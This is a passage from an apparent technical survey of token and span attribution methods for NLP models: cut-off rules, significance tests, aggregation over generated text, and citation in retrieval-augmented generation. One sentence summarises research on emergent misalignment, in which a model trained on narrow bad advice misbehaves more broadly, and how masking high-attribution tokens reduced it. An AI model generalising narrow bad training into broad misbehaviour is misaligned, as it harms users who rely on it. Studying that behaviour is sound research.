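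With this rule, agreement between pairs of methods averaged 0.61 for tokens and 0.69 for spans, on a scale from 0.5 (the two methods select nothing in common) to 1 (they select exactly the same items). This means that both methods selected about 22% of the tokens and 38% of the spans that either one selected. Random selections gave 0.54 for tokens and 0.57 for spans, so agreement exceeded chance by 0.07 for tokens and 0.12 for spans.

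However, those random selections used a fixed four tokens per text, while the variable rule selected about seven for some methods, and larger selections overlap more by chance. Kamp and colleagues also ran a fairer check by shuffling each method's scores and applying the variable rule to the result. Averaged over the six methods, agreement with the shuffled scores was 0.58 for tokens and 0.66 for spans. Compared with these figures, the advantage over chance is about 0.03 for both, which removes most of the evidence that methods agree better on spans. The spans averaged only 1.6 tokens, so the result might differ for longer phrases.

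The shuffling test also revealed a problem with the cut-off. Integrated Gradients without the final multiplication agreed less with every other method than with its own shuffled scores. Kamp and colleagues therefore tried other cut-offs, all of which still compared each token's score with those of its neighbours. The table shows the range, across the six methods, of the average number of tokens selected.

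| Cut-off | All scores | Positive scores only |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.5–7.3 | 3.3–4.6 |
| Median | 6.2–7.4 | 4.5–6.2 |
| Mean plus one standard deviation | 2.2–2.7 | 1.7–2.4 |
| Mean plus two standard deviations | 0.6–1.4 | 0.6–1.4 |

The mean of the positive scores came closest to the human average of four. It also excludes negative peaks, since no negative score can exceed a positive cut-off. If the cut-off is instead the mean of all scores, and that mean is −0.05, a token with −0.02 between two tokens with −0.10 is above the mean and higher than its neighbours, so it counts as important evidence for the prediction.

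Kamp and colleagues report that this cut-off passed the shuffling test for every method, but the margin was very small. The lowest agreement only equalled the shuffled result, to two decimal places, for four of the six methods on tokens and three on spans. The mean of the positive scores is still a reasonable default for signed token scores, though the evidence comes from one small model and one task. Its tendency to match the length of human highlights bears on how plausible the explanations are, but doesn't show that they are faithful to the model.

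### Letting the model's output set the length

None of these rules checks whether the model's output depends on the selected words. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, choose the length for each text by running the model:

1. Score the tokens and set a maximum length, such as 20% of the text.
2. Mask the highest-scoring token, then the top two, and so on up to the maximum. For a contiguous explanation, mask the best run of each length instead.
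3. Measure how far the predicted probabilities move from those for the full text.
4. Keep the length that causes the largest change.

Suppose the maximum for the running example is four tokens, and masking the top one, two, three and four changes the output by 0.30, 0.38, 0.55 and 0.52. The method keeps three tokens because masking three changes the output most. Masking the fourth as well could reduce the change if that token had been lowering the positive score.

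A fixed percentage can be too low for a short text. In the review "It's just incredibly dull", a limit of 20% selected only "incredibly". The flexible method, with a maximum of 40%, selected "incredibly dull".

Chrysostomou and Aletras tested six scoring methods on four datasets. The average length of the selected text fell from 20% of the full text to 15% or 16% on three datasets and from 10% to 7% on the fourth. They then measured comprehensiveness, which is higher when removing the selected words lowers the predicted class's probability more, and sufficiency, which is higher when the selected words alone preserve that probability.

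| Type of explanation | Comprehensiveness rose | Unchanged | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tokens | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| Contiguous run | 16 | 6 | 2 |

The benefit is therefore fairly clear for runs but not for separate tokens. Sufficiency fell in 42 of the 48 cases, probably because shorter excerpts contain less information. Comprehensiveness never rose on the film-review sentences, which average 18 words. This is hard to explain, because the maximum length was among the candidates, so the chosen length should have changed the output at least as much as the maximum did.

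Choosing the scoring method for each text helped more than choosing the explanation length for each text. On the reading-comprehension dataset, comprehensiveness for separate tokens was 0.42 when both were fixed. It rose to 0.46 when only the length varied, 0.59 when only the scoring method varied, and 0.62 when both did. These gains are partly a result of the design, which selects explanations by a measure very similar to the one used to evaluate them.

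The search runs the model once for each length. For long texts, Chrysostomou and Aletras increased the length in steps of 2% of the text, which made the search about seven times faster with similar results.

Even this search tests only sets that follow the token ranking, but the best individual tokens do not always form the best set. *When Exact Token Importance Is Not Enough* (2026) gives a small example with four tokens in an attention layer, whose output is a weighted average of the tokens' values. The weights are 0.2, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and the values are 4, −2, 1 and 2.7, so the full output is 2.15. The fourth and first tokens rank highest when each token is removed separately. But when the weights of the remaining tokens are rescaled to add up to 1, keeping only those two gives an output of 3.07, while keeping only the third and fourth gives 2.21, which is much closer to the full output.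 The first token's large value partly offsets the second token's negative value, so keeping one without the other distorts the result.

### Setting the cut-off in advance

Recent papers use very different cut-offs because they select tokens for different purposes. *TAME* (2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow bad advice starts to misbehave more broadly. Masking the 40% of tokens with the highest attribution reduced this misbehaviour 23-fold in a Llama model and 36-fold in a Qwen model. A large share suits an intervention that should miss as little as possible. In an explanation meant for a reader, the same cut-off would highlight eight of the 19 tokens in the running example, including five of the seven tied words in span C.

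*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) selects neurons by their attribution score as a share of the target, with a default cut-off of 0.5%. The same approach suits token scores that satisfy completeness, because they sum to the total being explained and the cut-off is then a share of that total. In the running example, where the total is 0.94, "not", "warm" and "funny" pass a 10% cut-off. Lowering it to 5% also admits the seven words of span C.

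An analyst who has examples with known answers can use them to set the cut-off. *MultAttnAttrib* (2026), which finds the passages and images that support an answer, scores text in sliding windows. It chooses the cut-offs that give the highest F1 score on a calibration set, then keeps them fixed for new documents. Text and images have separate cut-offs, and if nothing passes, the method uses the highest scores. Calibrating the cut-off is better than choosing a round number if the calibration texts resemble the later ones.

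The choice of cut-off can also distort comparisons between methods. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) trained a small network, ExpNet, to predict which tokens people would highlight. ExpNet marks every token with a predicted probability above 0.5, or the top token if none passes. The other methods marked a fixed number of tokens in every text: 3 for film reviews, 15 for sentences with grammatical errors and 9 for hate speech. ExpNet had the highest F1 score on all three tasks, but on a measure that needs no cut-off it led only on film reviews. Part of its F1 advantage may therefore come from varying the number of tokens it marks.

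The fixed cut-off of 15 tokens was especially unsuitable for the grammar task, where most sentences have fewer than 15 words. It selected nearly every token, which may be why the 12 established methods all had F1 scores between 0.32 and 0.36.

An analyst without calibration data can at least check how much the selection changes with the cut-off. In the running example, every cut-off from just above 0.06 to just below 0.18 selects the same three words, "not", "warm" and "funny". The selection is much less stable at a cut-off of 0.05 or 0.06, where a small change adds or removes all seven words of span C.

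## Testing whether a span's score exceeds chance

A span can pass a cut-off with a score that chance could easily produce. Every text has a highest-scoring span, even if all its scores are noise. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) highlighted the five words in a clinical prompt that most affected a model's answers, but none of the five effects was statistically significant.

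A significance test compares a score with its distribution under a null hypothesis, which defines what "chance" means. The p-value is the probability of a score at least as extreme if the null hypothesis is true. At least three null hypotheses are relevant to spans:

| Null hypothesis | What a small p-value supports |
|---|---|
| The scores are arranged at random over the text | High scores are concentrated in the span |
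| The true score is zero, and the estimate reflects only sampling noise | More sampling would not bring the score to zero |
| The model's output does not depend on the span, given the rest of the text | These words change the output more than plausible replacements do |

### Shuffling the 19 scores

To test for random arrangement, shuffle the token scores many times and record the span's sum each time. For a span of $n$ tokens in a text of $N$, the standardised sum is

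$$z = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i - n\mu}{\sigma\sqrt{n\,\frac{N-n}{N-1}}},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of all $N$ scores. The fraction under the root corrects for sampling without replacement, since each score can appear only once in a shuffle. If the span were the whole text, the fraction would be zero, because shuffling cannot change the total.

In the running example, $\mu = 0.049$ and $\sigma = 0.202$. The last column gives the exact p-value, the share of all possible sets of $n$ scores with a sum at least as high as the span's.

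| Span | Sum | Expected sum | Standard deviation | $z$ | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, "not at all bad" | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.37 | −0.21 | 0.72 |
| B, "warm and funny" | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.15 |
| C, "in the second half of the story" | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.41 |

None of the spans stands out. Counting or shuffling is safer than using the normal distribution to convert $z$ into a p-value, because "not" and "bad" dominate the variance. "Not" alone has a $z$ of 2.82, which would give a p-value of 0.002 under a normal distribution. But one of the 19 tokens must have the highest score, so the exact p-value is 1/19, or 0.053. For the same reason, a cut-off at the mean plus two standard deviations is not a significance test.

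Shuffling also separates neighbouring scores. An alternative test keeps the scores in order and compares the span's sum with the sums of all runs of three tokens in the sentence. Four of the 17 runs have a sum of at least 0.40, so the p-value for "warm and funny" rises to 0.24. The smallest possible p-value is 1/17, or 0.059, so no three-token span in this sentence could reach the usual 0.05 level.

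Neither version of the test runs the model, so neither can show whether the model used the span. If a model relied equally on every word, all the scores would be the same and no span would stand out. A faulty attribution method that always gave high scores to the first few words would produce a small p-value for a span made up of those words.

### How the null model changes a conclusion

Han and Kim (2026), in *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, show how much test results depend on the definition of chance. They study models that predict whether a protein binds to a stretch of DNA. Each protein recognises a short pattern called a motif, and they measure how much of the known motif lies inside the highest-scoring window of the same length. An analyst could use the same test to check whether an explanation finds a phrase known to matter.

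If the window's position is random, the expected overlap for a motif of length $L$ in a sequence of length $N$ is

$$\pi_0 = \frac{L}{N-L+1}.$$

With 512 DNA letters, this ranges from 0.012 to 0.043 across 268 proteins, so equal recovery rates can mean different things. Motifs also tend to lie near the centre, because researchers crop the sequences around binding sites. Han and Kim therefore calculated a second chance level from the motifs' actual positions. They applied both to results for five proteins that an earlier study had sorted into three classes:

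| Protein | Earlier classification | Recovery ÷ uniform chance | Recovery ÷ position-based chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF | Positive control | 15.3 | 6.2 |
| MAX | Positive control | 15.4 | 6.2 |
| GATA1 | Degraded recovery | 13.3 | 6.6 |
| SP1 | Complete failure | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| TBP | Complete failure | 1.5 | 0.8 |

SP1 and TBP are above chance by the uniform standard but below it by the position-based one. GATA1 moves from slightly behind the positive controls to slightly ahead. Han and Kim read these recovery rates off a published graph, so they treat them only as a consistency check. On their own models, GATA1 already had a higher raw recovery rate than MAX (0.50 against 0.34), so the chance correction did not move it ahead.

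Han and Kim use the uniform chance level only to set the zero point of an adjusted score, $(s-\pi)/(1-\pi)$, where $s$ is the recovery rate and $\pi$ the chance level. They don't calculate p-values from it, because a realistic null model may have the same mean but a larger variance. To test significance, they recommend using shuffled DNA that preserves how often each pair of letters occurs together. For text, a comparable control might be to compare a noun phrase only with other noun phrases of the same length. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which tests claims about how models explain their own answers, similarly recommends that a control remove the variable of interest but match the other structure that could produce the result.

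The formula for $\pi_0$ assumes that the target is far from both ends of the text, so it can give too high a value in short texts. For span C, it gives 7/13, or 0.54, whereas averaging the overlap over all 13 possible runs gives 0.37.

### Sampling noise and the error of a sum

LIME and most Shapley implementations rely on random samples, so the simplest check is to repeat the calculation with new seeds and report the spread of the span's scores.

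Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, get intervals from a single run. Their methods, BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, treat the scores as unknown coefficients in a Bayesian regression, which yields a joint distribution for all of them. To check the 95% intervals, they calculated them from 100 perturbed inputs and counted how often they contained the scores computed from 10,000. This happened 91% to 97% of the time for BayesLIME and 88% to 98% for BayesSHAP. Their tests used images and tables, not text.

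The same regression predicts how many perturbations are needed to reach a chosen precision. Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many perturbations. For images of the digit 4, the estimates ranged from 200 to 20,000 depending on the image and the precision, so one fixed number of perturbations will not suit every input.

An interval for a span needs more than the intervals for its tokens. The variance of a sum is

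$$\operatorname{Var}\Big(\sum_i a_i\Big) = \sum_i \operatorname{Var}(a_i) + 2\sum_{i<j}\operatorname{Cov}(a_i,a_j).$$

Suppose each token's score in "warm and funny" has a standard error of 0.05. If the errors are independent, the sum of the scores has a standard error of 0.087. This rises to 0.122 if every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, and falls to 0.039 if the correlation is −0.4.

Completeness makes some covariances negative, because an error that raises one score must lower others. If all 19 tokens had equal variances and every pair had the same correlation, that correlation would be −1/18. The sum for the whole text would then have no error, but treating the tokens as independent would give it a standard error of 0.22.

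Several methods estimate these covariances. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) calculates several smaller independent estimates while accumulating samples for the main one. *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates* (2023) describes a bootstrap, which resamples the model outputs already collected and refits the scores. *The Explanation Game* (2019) covers the case where baselines are drawn at random from a reference distribution, and uses the spread of the Shapley values across baselines. A simpler method for a span is to sum its token scores within each independent run and calculate the standard error of those totals, which automatically includes the covariances.

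*Improving KernelSHAP* also suggests that sampling stop when the largest standard deviation falls to, say, 1% of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. In the running example, the gap is 1.20, so sampling would stop at a standard deviation of 0.012. This rule applies to single tokens, so the error of a span's sum could still be larger.

A narrow interval shows that the estimate is precise, but the span may still be unimportant, because with enough samples even a score of 0.001 will differ significantly from zero. Integrated Gradients with a fixed baseline involves no random sampling, so it has no sampling error for this test to measure.

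These intervals also leave out variation between training runs. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) isolates that variation by fine-tuning 200 copies of a model with different seeds and explaining their predictions with a deterministic method. In Han and Kim's study, the interval for CTCF's adjusted recovery was ±0.019 within one run, while the standard deviation between runs was 0.066. For GATA1, three runs differed by at most 0.009, but two more runs came out about 0.17 lower.

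### Replacing the span with plausible words

To test whether the output depends on the span, Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2019), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, compare the original words with random replacements:

1. Record the model's output $t$ on the original text.
2. Sample a replacement for the span from a model of what could plausibly appear there, given the rest of the text, and record the new output $\tilde t^{(k)}$.
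3. Repeat this $K$ times and calculate

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{k : \tilde t^{(k)} \ge t\}}{K+1}.$$

If three of 99 randomly drawn replacements for "warm and funny" gave a positive-review score at least as high as the original, the p-value would be (3 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 0.04. Adding one to both counts keeps the p-value valid with a finite number of draws. It also means that 19 draws can never give a p-value below 0.05.

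Taken literally, the null hypothesis that the output does not depend on the span is nearly always false, because almost any change to a neural network's input alters its output slightly. Burns and colleagues instead ask whether the original output is unusually high compared with the outputs when the span is replaced.

The test's result depends on the replacements. As in Sampling and Occlusion, a language model tends to choose words that fit the context, so it may replace "warm and funny" with other praise. The phrase could then fail the test even if deleting it would sharply lower the score. Unrealistic replacements can instead make an unimportant feature pass. In one of Burns and colleagues' image examples, the test selected a patch of empty sky as important to the label "airship" because the image generator had filled the patch badly. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*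 (2026) uses a similar idea to score tokens, comparing a response's probability with and without fixing the token's value.

*SHAP-XRT* (Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues, 2022) extends the test to any context. It keeps a chosen set of features, samples the others, and tests whether adding the feature of interest changes the distribution of outputs. Keeping all the remaining text gives Burns and colleagues' test, which corresponds to the deletion effect, while keeping none of it corresponds to the feature's contribution alone. A phrase can be significant in one of these contexts but not the other.

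Teneggi and colleagues prove how these p-values relate to Shapley values when the output is a probability. At the 0.05 level, a feature's average contribution in one context must exceed 0.95 for its size alone to imply that the test should reject the null hypothesis. Even the total for the whole running example, 0.94, is below this threshold. A smaller contribution may still be significant, but the analyst has to run the test to find out. The test is one-sided, so for a word such as "bad" the analyst should test the probability of a negative review.

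### Testing many spans

If none of the running example's 190 contiguous spans mattered, testing each at the 0.05 level would produce 9.5 false positives on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, which gives 0.00026 here. A randomisation test needs at least 3,799 replacements per span to reach a p-value that small, or about 720,000 model runs for the sentence. If only three spans are tested, and they are chosen in advance, the level is 0.017 and 59 replacements per span are enough.

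The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the reported results. It sorts the $m$ p-values in ascending order, finds the largest rank $i$ whose p-value is at most $i\alpha/m$, and reports every result up to that rank. With p-values of 0.012, 0.030 and 0.200 and $\alpha = 0.05$, it reports two spans, while Bonferroni reports one. Its guarantee holds for independent tests and many positively related ones. For overlapping spans, the stricter Benjamini–Yekutieli version is safer because it allows any kind of dependence.

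Burns and colleagues also propose a test that needs less computation because it uses only one replacement per feature. If a feature is unimportant, replacing it is as likely to raise the output as to lower it, so the number of large rises indicates how many of the large falls are probably due to chance. At a false discovery rate of 15%, the test must select at least seven features or none, so it could never select any from a set of three spans.

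They used a two-sided version, with two replacements per feature, on 95,518 words from 1,000 film reviews and a BERT classifier. It selected about 4% of the words, or about four per review, including "terrible" and "disappointed". With so few per review, the cut-off must have been calculated from many reviews together. In their proof for pooled texts, the limit is the 15% multiplied by the number of words per review, which is far above 100% and so guarantees nothing. But in simulations with a 20% target, the actual rate never exceeded 21.2%. They tested single words and left spans to future work.

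### Testing a span chosen for its high score

An ordinary p-value is too small if the analyst chose the span because it scored highest. For example, "not at all" has the highest sum of any run of three tokens, +0.70. Its $z$ of 1.67 looks significant at the 0.05 level in a one-sided normal test, and its exact p-value is 0.076. But the analyst searched for the best run, so the test should repeat that search on each shuffle. About 75% of shuffles contain a run of three tokens with a sum of at least +0.70, so the correct p-value is about 0.75.

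Correcting for every candidate span, not just the reported one, also removes the bias. With many texts, one can instead choose on one set and test on another. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, did this for attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. They chose eight heads using artificial prompts, then disabled them on questions in ordinary language. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random sets of heads matched by size and layer.

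Selective inference uses the same data to correct the p-value, comparing the result only with cases in which the procedure would have selected the same region. *Statistical Test for Saliency Maps of Graph Neural Networks via Selective Inference* (2025) does this for parts of a graph, and *Bounded P-values in Parametric Programming-based Selective Inference* (2023) does it for image regions above a score cut-off. The image test checks whether the selected pixels differ on average from the others, so a valid p-value can show that the region looks different but not that the model's output depends on it.

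### Significance tests in recent language-model work

*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tests whether the top 20% of tokens preserve a model's prediction better than 50 random sets of the same size. In 18 of 56 comparisons that deleted the remaining text, the selected tokens beat fewer than half of the random sets. Six of those 18 were within three percentage points of half, so they are weak evidence that the explanations were worse than random. The win rate is also easy to mistake for a significance level. In the paper's worked example, an explanation that beats 46 of 50 random sets counts as faithful, but the paper's formula gives a p-value of 5/51, or 0.098. A span should be compared with random contiguous runs of the same length, because scattered words make a less natural input.

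Text generation adds another source of chance, because the same prompt can produce different answers. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, sample several answers to an original prompt and to a changed one. They measure how similar the answers are in meaning, then shuffle the answers between the two prompts to get a p-value. The change can be anything, including removing a phrase.

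The paper recommends a Bonferroni correction when testing many changes, but its main table uses uncorrected significance levels. The table marks 18 of 72 combinations of model and assigned role as significant, when about four would be expected by chance alone. At most two would remain significant after correcting for all 72 tests.

Rauba and colleagues' related method for single words, which produced the clinical example, averages p-values over several replacements for each word. An average of p-values is not generally a valid p-value, and Teneggi and colleagues double their average to make it valid. Rauba and colleagues leave phrases and sentences to future work, partly because estimates at the word, phrase and sentence levels are correlated.

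Other studies test averages over many texts. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.197 between an attribution measure and text quality over 32,000 pooled observations. With that many observations, this correlation can be highly significant even though it accounts for only 4% of the variance. It gives almost no information about whether a particular span matters.

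## Explaining a generated phrase or sentence

A classifier gives one output to explain, but a language model generates text one token at a time, and each generated token has its own set of attribution scores. The scores for a generated phrase therefore form a table, with a row for each input token and a column for each output token. To measure how much a phrase in the prompt contributed to a phrase in the answer, the analyst has to combine the scores across the prompt phrase's rows and the answer phrase's columns.

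### Combining both sides of the table

Suppose a language model summarises the running example as "well worth seeing". The invented scores below show how much "not" and "bad" contributed to the log-probability of each word in the summary. The other words of "not at all bad" score 0.

| Input word | "well" | "worth" | "seeing" | Sum | Absmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +1.1 | +0.5 |
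| "bad" | −0.6 | −0.4 | +0.1 | −0.9 | −0.6 |
| Sum | −0.1 | −0.1 | +0.4 | +0.2 | |
| Absmax | −0.6 | −0.4 | +0.3 | | −0.6 |

Summing gives +0.2 whichever side is aggregated first, because both orders add the same six numbers. Using absmax on both sides gives −0.6 in either order, because both orders select the score with the largest magnitude in the table. The order could matter only if a positive and a negative score tied for the largest magnitude.

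The order does matter when absmax on one side meets a sum on the other. Suppose the analyst uses absmax for the input words and a sum for the output words:

- Absmax first leaves −0.6, −0.4 and +0.3 for the three output words, which sum to −0.7.
- Summing first gives +1.1 for "not" and −0.9 for "bad", and absmax then picks +1.1.

The order of the two rules determines whether the phrase looks like evidence against the summary or strong evidence for it. A report that mixes rules should state the rules and their order.

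### Using the phrase's log-probability as the target

The sum has a further advantage for generated text, because a phrase's log-probability is itself the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities:

$$\log P(y_1,\dots,y_K \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log P(y_k \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{k-1}).$$

Integrated Gradients, Shapley and occlusion scores computed with the same baseline add across targets, just as they subtract for contrastive targets, so adding the columns gives the same result as explaining the whole phrase at once. In the table, the input phrase is credited with raising the summary's log-probability by 0.2, or multiplying its probability by about 1.22. The words already generated must stay in place in both the input and the baseline, because otherwise some of the total goes to them instead of the prompt.

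Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, define the target for a generated span in this way, but their method does not quite explain it. For one output token, HETA gives input token $i$ the score

$$M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i).$$

$M_i$ is the token's share of the attention flow that reaches the output position. $S_i$ measures how sharply the log-probability curves as the token's embedding changes, and $I_i$ measures how far the predicted distribution moves when the token is masked. The weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ both default to 0.5. For a phrase, HETA sums these scores over the output positions.

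None of the terms in HETA's total can be negative, so opposite effects cannot cancel. If masking a word raised the log-probability of one output token by 0.6 and lowered that of another by 0.6, the phrase's log-probability would stay the same, but the word would still get a positive score from both tokens. The total therefore measures how sensitive the phrase's tokens are to an input word, not whether the word made the phrase more likely.

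The curvature term should help where a gradient is zero but a larger change would still affect the output, unless the second derivatives are zero too. Pramanik and colleagues illustrate the problem with zero gradients using a function that stays at 0 until $x_1 + x_2$ exceeds 2. Raising $x_1$ from 0 to 2.1 while $x_2$ stays at 0 raises the output to 0.1, but the gradient and second derivatives at (0, 0) are all zero, so the curvature term would miss this effect.

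HETA averaged an F1 score of 0.81 across four language models on a test of multi-token targets, compared with 0.63 for the next best method and 0.49 for Integrated Gradients. The comparison changed the whole scoring method, so it doesn't show that adding scores across output positions is better than another rule. The computation required grows roughly in proportion to the number of output tokens.

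### Averaging and weighting the output tokens

For a given output phrase, dividing the input spans' scores by the number of tokens in the phrase cannot change their ranking, because every score is divided by the same number. This division only helps when comparing explanations of phrases with different lengths. Dividing each score by the length of its input span can change the ranking, as it can for a classifier.

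*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* averages over both the source and output tokens, which would give 0.2/6 = 0.03 in the table. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* sums over the source tokens and averages over the output tokens, which would give 0.2/3 = 0.07. Summing keeps the full contribution of a long source, while averaging over the output still makes short and long outputs comparable.

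Averaging treats every output token as equally important. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PromptExp*, compare this with weighting by confidence. For each of several output tokens, they calculate Integrated Gradients scores and rescale the prompt's share to a fixed total. They then combine the scores in one of two ways:

- **Equal weighting** takes five output tokens at regular intervals, such as the 1st, 4th, 7th, 10th and 13th of 13, and gives each a weight of 1/5.
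- **Confidence weighting** takes the five output tokens to which the model gave the highest probability, and uses those probabilities as weights.

They tested both on Llama-2, a 2023 model. In a sentiment task, they replaced the most or least important words with random ones and counted how often the answer changed. In a second task, they added "Give a short answer" to prompts and checked whether answers shortened more when this instruction had a higher score.

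| Test | Equal weighting | Confidence weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changed, most important words replaced | 55% | 68% |
| Answer changed, least important words replaced | 36% | 32% |
| Correlation with shortening, score of the instruction | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Correlation with shortening, score of the other text | 0.17 | 0.10 |

Confidence weighting did better in every row, but the two schemes also chose different output tokens, so the weights may not be the reason. The sentiment task is also a poor test of weighting because the prompt asked for a single word, "POSITIVE" or "NEGATIVE", which leaves few output tokens to weight.

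Confidence weighting is also questionable in principle, because a model is often most confident about tokens that its own earlier words have already determined, such as "Francisco" after "San". The token that the prompt decided may be one the model was less confident about. If the probabilities of "well", "worth" and "seeing" were 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, the weighted total for "bad" would be −0.39 instead of −0.9, mostly because "well", the word that "bad" affected most, would hardly count.

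Dong and colleagues also tried masking each prompt token and measuring how much the meaning of the complete output changed. This method avoids combining output tokens. It matched confidence weighting on the first row of the table, at 68%, and did better on the second and third, at 29% and 0.33.

### Learning the weights from ablations

An analyst can also compute attribution scores from attention weights, which a transformer already produces. Some attention heads pick out relevant text much better than others, so AT2, the method in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, learns how much weight to give each head from the effects of removing text. In one example, where a model answers a question about a kicker's shortest field goal, the head with the largest learned weight attends to relevant text in the match report, while the head with the smallest attends to unrelated text.

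AT2 works as follows:

1. For each head, add up the attention from the output to the tokens of a source, and average over the output tokens.
2. Remove random halves of the sources from many training examples, and record how the probability of the original output changes.
3. Learn one weight per head, so that the weighted attention predicts these changes as well as possible.
4. For a new output, apply the same weights without removing anything.

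AT2 learns weights only for the attention heads, so it still counts every output token equally. Training used 2,000 examples with 32 removals each, or 64,000 model runs. A method that fits a new linear model to each output, using 32 runs, would reach the same total after 2,000 outputs. Once trained, AT2 takes less than half the time of one model run to attribute each output.

On Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, AT2 predicted the effects of removing text about as well as linear models fitted separately to each output using many removals. It beat a plain average over heads, which did particularly badly on Phi-3.5-mini. It also worked when the training examples came from a general dataset rather than the task, and when the sources were sentences even though it was trained on single tokens. Training on removals gives AT2 an advantage in tests that remove text, but the transfer to new datasets suggests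 that its learned weights capture something stable about each model.

### Taking the union of each token's evidence

*Attention with Dependency Parsing Augmentation for Fine-Grained Attribution* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2024) keeps the two highest-scoring document tokens for each token of the generated phrase. The phrase's evidence is the union of these sets, minus any token that stands apart from the rest. When several output tokens select the same document token, its scores are added, so the method is a sum with a cut-off in each column. The cut-off removes negative scores and weak but widespread support. If we kept only the top input word for each output word in the table, "not" would be the only evidence and "bad" would be lost.

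The second part of their method addresses a limit of most language models, which process each token without access to later text. In "The company earned one million dollars in 2012", the model's internal state at "one" contains no information about dollars or the year. Ding and colleagues use a dependency tree to find the verb that governs a token and the other words attached to that verb, then add the evidence for all those words to the evidence for the token.

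They tested whether the methods found the passage or sentence that annotators had marked as the source of a phrase. The table gives accuracy in percent on two datasets. The attribution scores were computed from the similarity of internal states in two models from 2023 and 2024.

| Method | QuoteSum, Qwen2 | QuoteSum, Llama 2 | VERI-GRAN, Qwen2 | VERI-GRAN, Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 80.4 | 77.1 | 67.1 | 64.5 |
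| Union | 80.0 | 80.1 | 73.1 | 65.3 |
| Average with parsing | 79.3 | 72.2 | 62.8 | 60.7 |
| Union with parsing | 89.4 | 88.6 | 81.9 | 80.3 |

Without parsing, the union does better than the average in three of the four columns, although Ding and colleagues write that it does worse. With parsing, the union leads by 10 to 20 points. They suggest that the extra words dilute the average. This comparison averages the phrase's internal states before scoring, so the results don't show how the union would compare with averaging finished scores.

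Parsing matters more than the union. For QuoteSum answers written by Qwen2, removing the passage chosen by an attention-based union lowered the phrase's log-probability by 4.1 to 4.6, compared with 5.9 to 6.0 for the average. With parsing, the union's figure rose to 6.2, close to the 6.4 for the best possible choice. Extending the phrase to its whole sentence worked less well than parsing. An analyst who wants the source of "one million dollars" should therefore explain the statement it belongs to, without the unrelated parts of the sentence.

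### From token scores to document citations

Systems that answer questions from retrieved documents often need a list of citations instead of scores. MIRAGE, the method in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024), produces this list by applying successive cut-offs. It first finds the answer tokens whose predicted probabilities shift most when the documents are missing. It then uses gradients or another attribution method to trace each shift to particular document tokens. In the version Ding and colleagues tested, the three highest-scoring document tokens count as evidence for each answer token, and a sentence cites every passage that contains any of this evidence.

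A rule that lets one token trigger a citation has the same length bias as the maximum. If each token had a 2% chance of pointing to a wrong document, independently of the others, a 20-token sentence would have a 33% chance of citing it.

LoDIT, the method in *Jointly Generating and Attributing Answers using Logits of Document-Identifier Tokens*, guards against this by requiring a set share of tokens to pass a threshold, as described in the section on cut-offs. It marks each document with a label such as "AA" and fine-tunes the model so that a label's logit at each generated token shows how much that document contributes. In the main experiments, the required share was 75%, and a token counted if the label's logit was above 3.

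The paper compares this rule with the maximum and the average on three question-answering datasets, using three ways of placing the labels. The scores combine correct answers, appropriate refusals and well-supported citations.

| Labels | Dataset | LoDIT's rule | Maximum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around each document | ASQA | 70.86 | 67.76 | 69.31 |
| Around each document | QAMPARI | 47.60 | 47.27 | 45.55 |
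| Around each document | ELI5 | 48.94 | 46.65 | 46.98 |
| Around each sentence | ASQA | 65.73 | 60.17 | 65.80 |
| Around each sentence | QAMPARI | 39.39 | 37.53 | 36.26 |
| Around each sentence | ELI5 | 42.54 | 37.97 | 42.23 |
| Before every word | ASQA | 68.05 | 55.01 | 66.07 |
| Before every word | QAMPARI | 43.34 | 42.85 | 40.94 |
| Before every word | ELI5 | 47.13 | 43.46 | 47.98 |

LoDIT's rule beats the maximum in all nine rows and the average in seven. The maximum beats the average only on QAMPARI, where the answers are lists of names. A single name may well be enough to identify the right document there, whereas an explanatory sentence in ASQA or ELI5 draws on its source throughout.

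Many of the gaps are too small to show which rule is better. The paper's main results give different scores for the same full method with two of the label placements, such as 42.27 instead of 39.39 on QAMPARI. With labels around each document, changing the required share of tokens from 75% to 25% lowers the score by only 0.8 to 1.7 points. The paper's explanation is that the fine-tuned model tends to give the same label a high logit throughout a sentence, which would make most rules agree. The rule also affects the answer itself, because LoDIT replaces it with a refusal if no document passes.

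MIRAGE scored 59.01, 29.54 and 41.63 on the three datasets, below LoDIT's best results. LoDIT was trained on about 20,000 examples of answers with sources, so its lead is weak evidence about the effect of the cut-offs alone.

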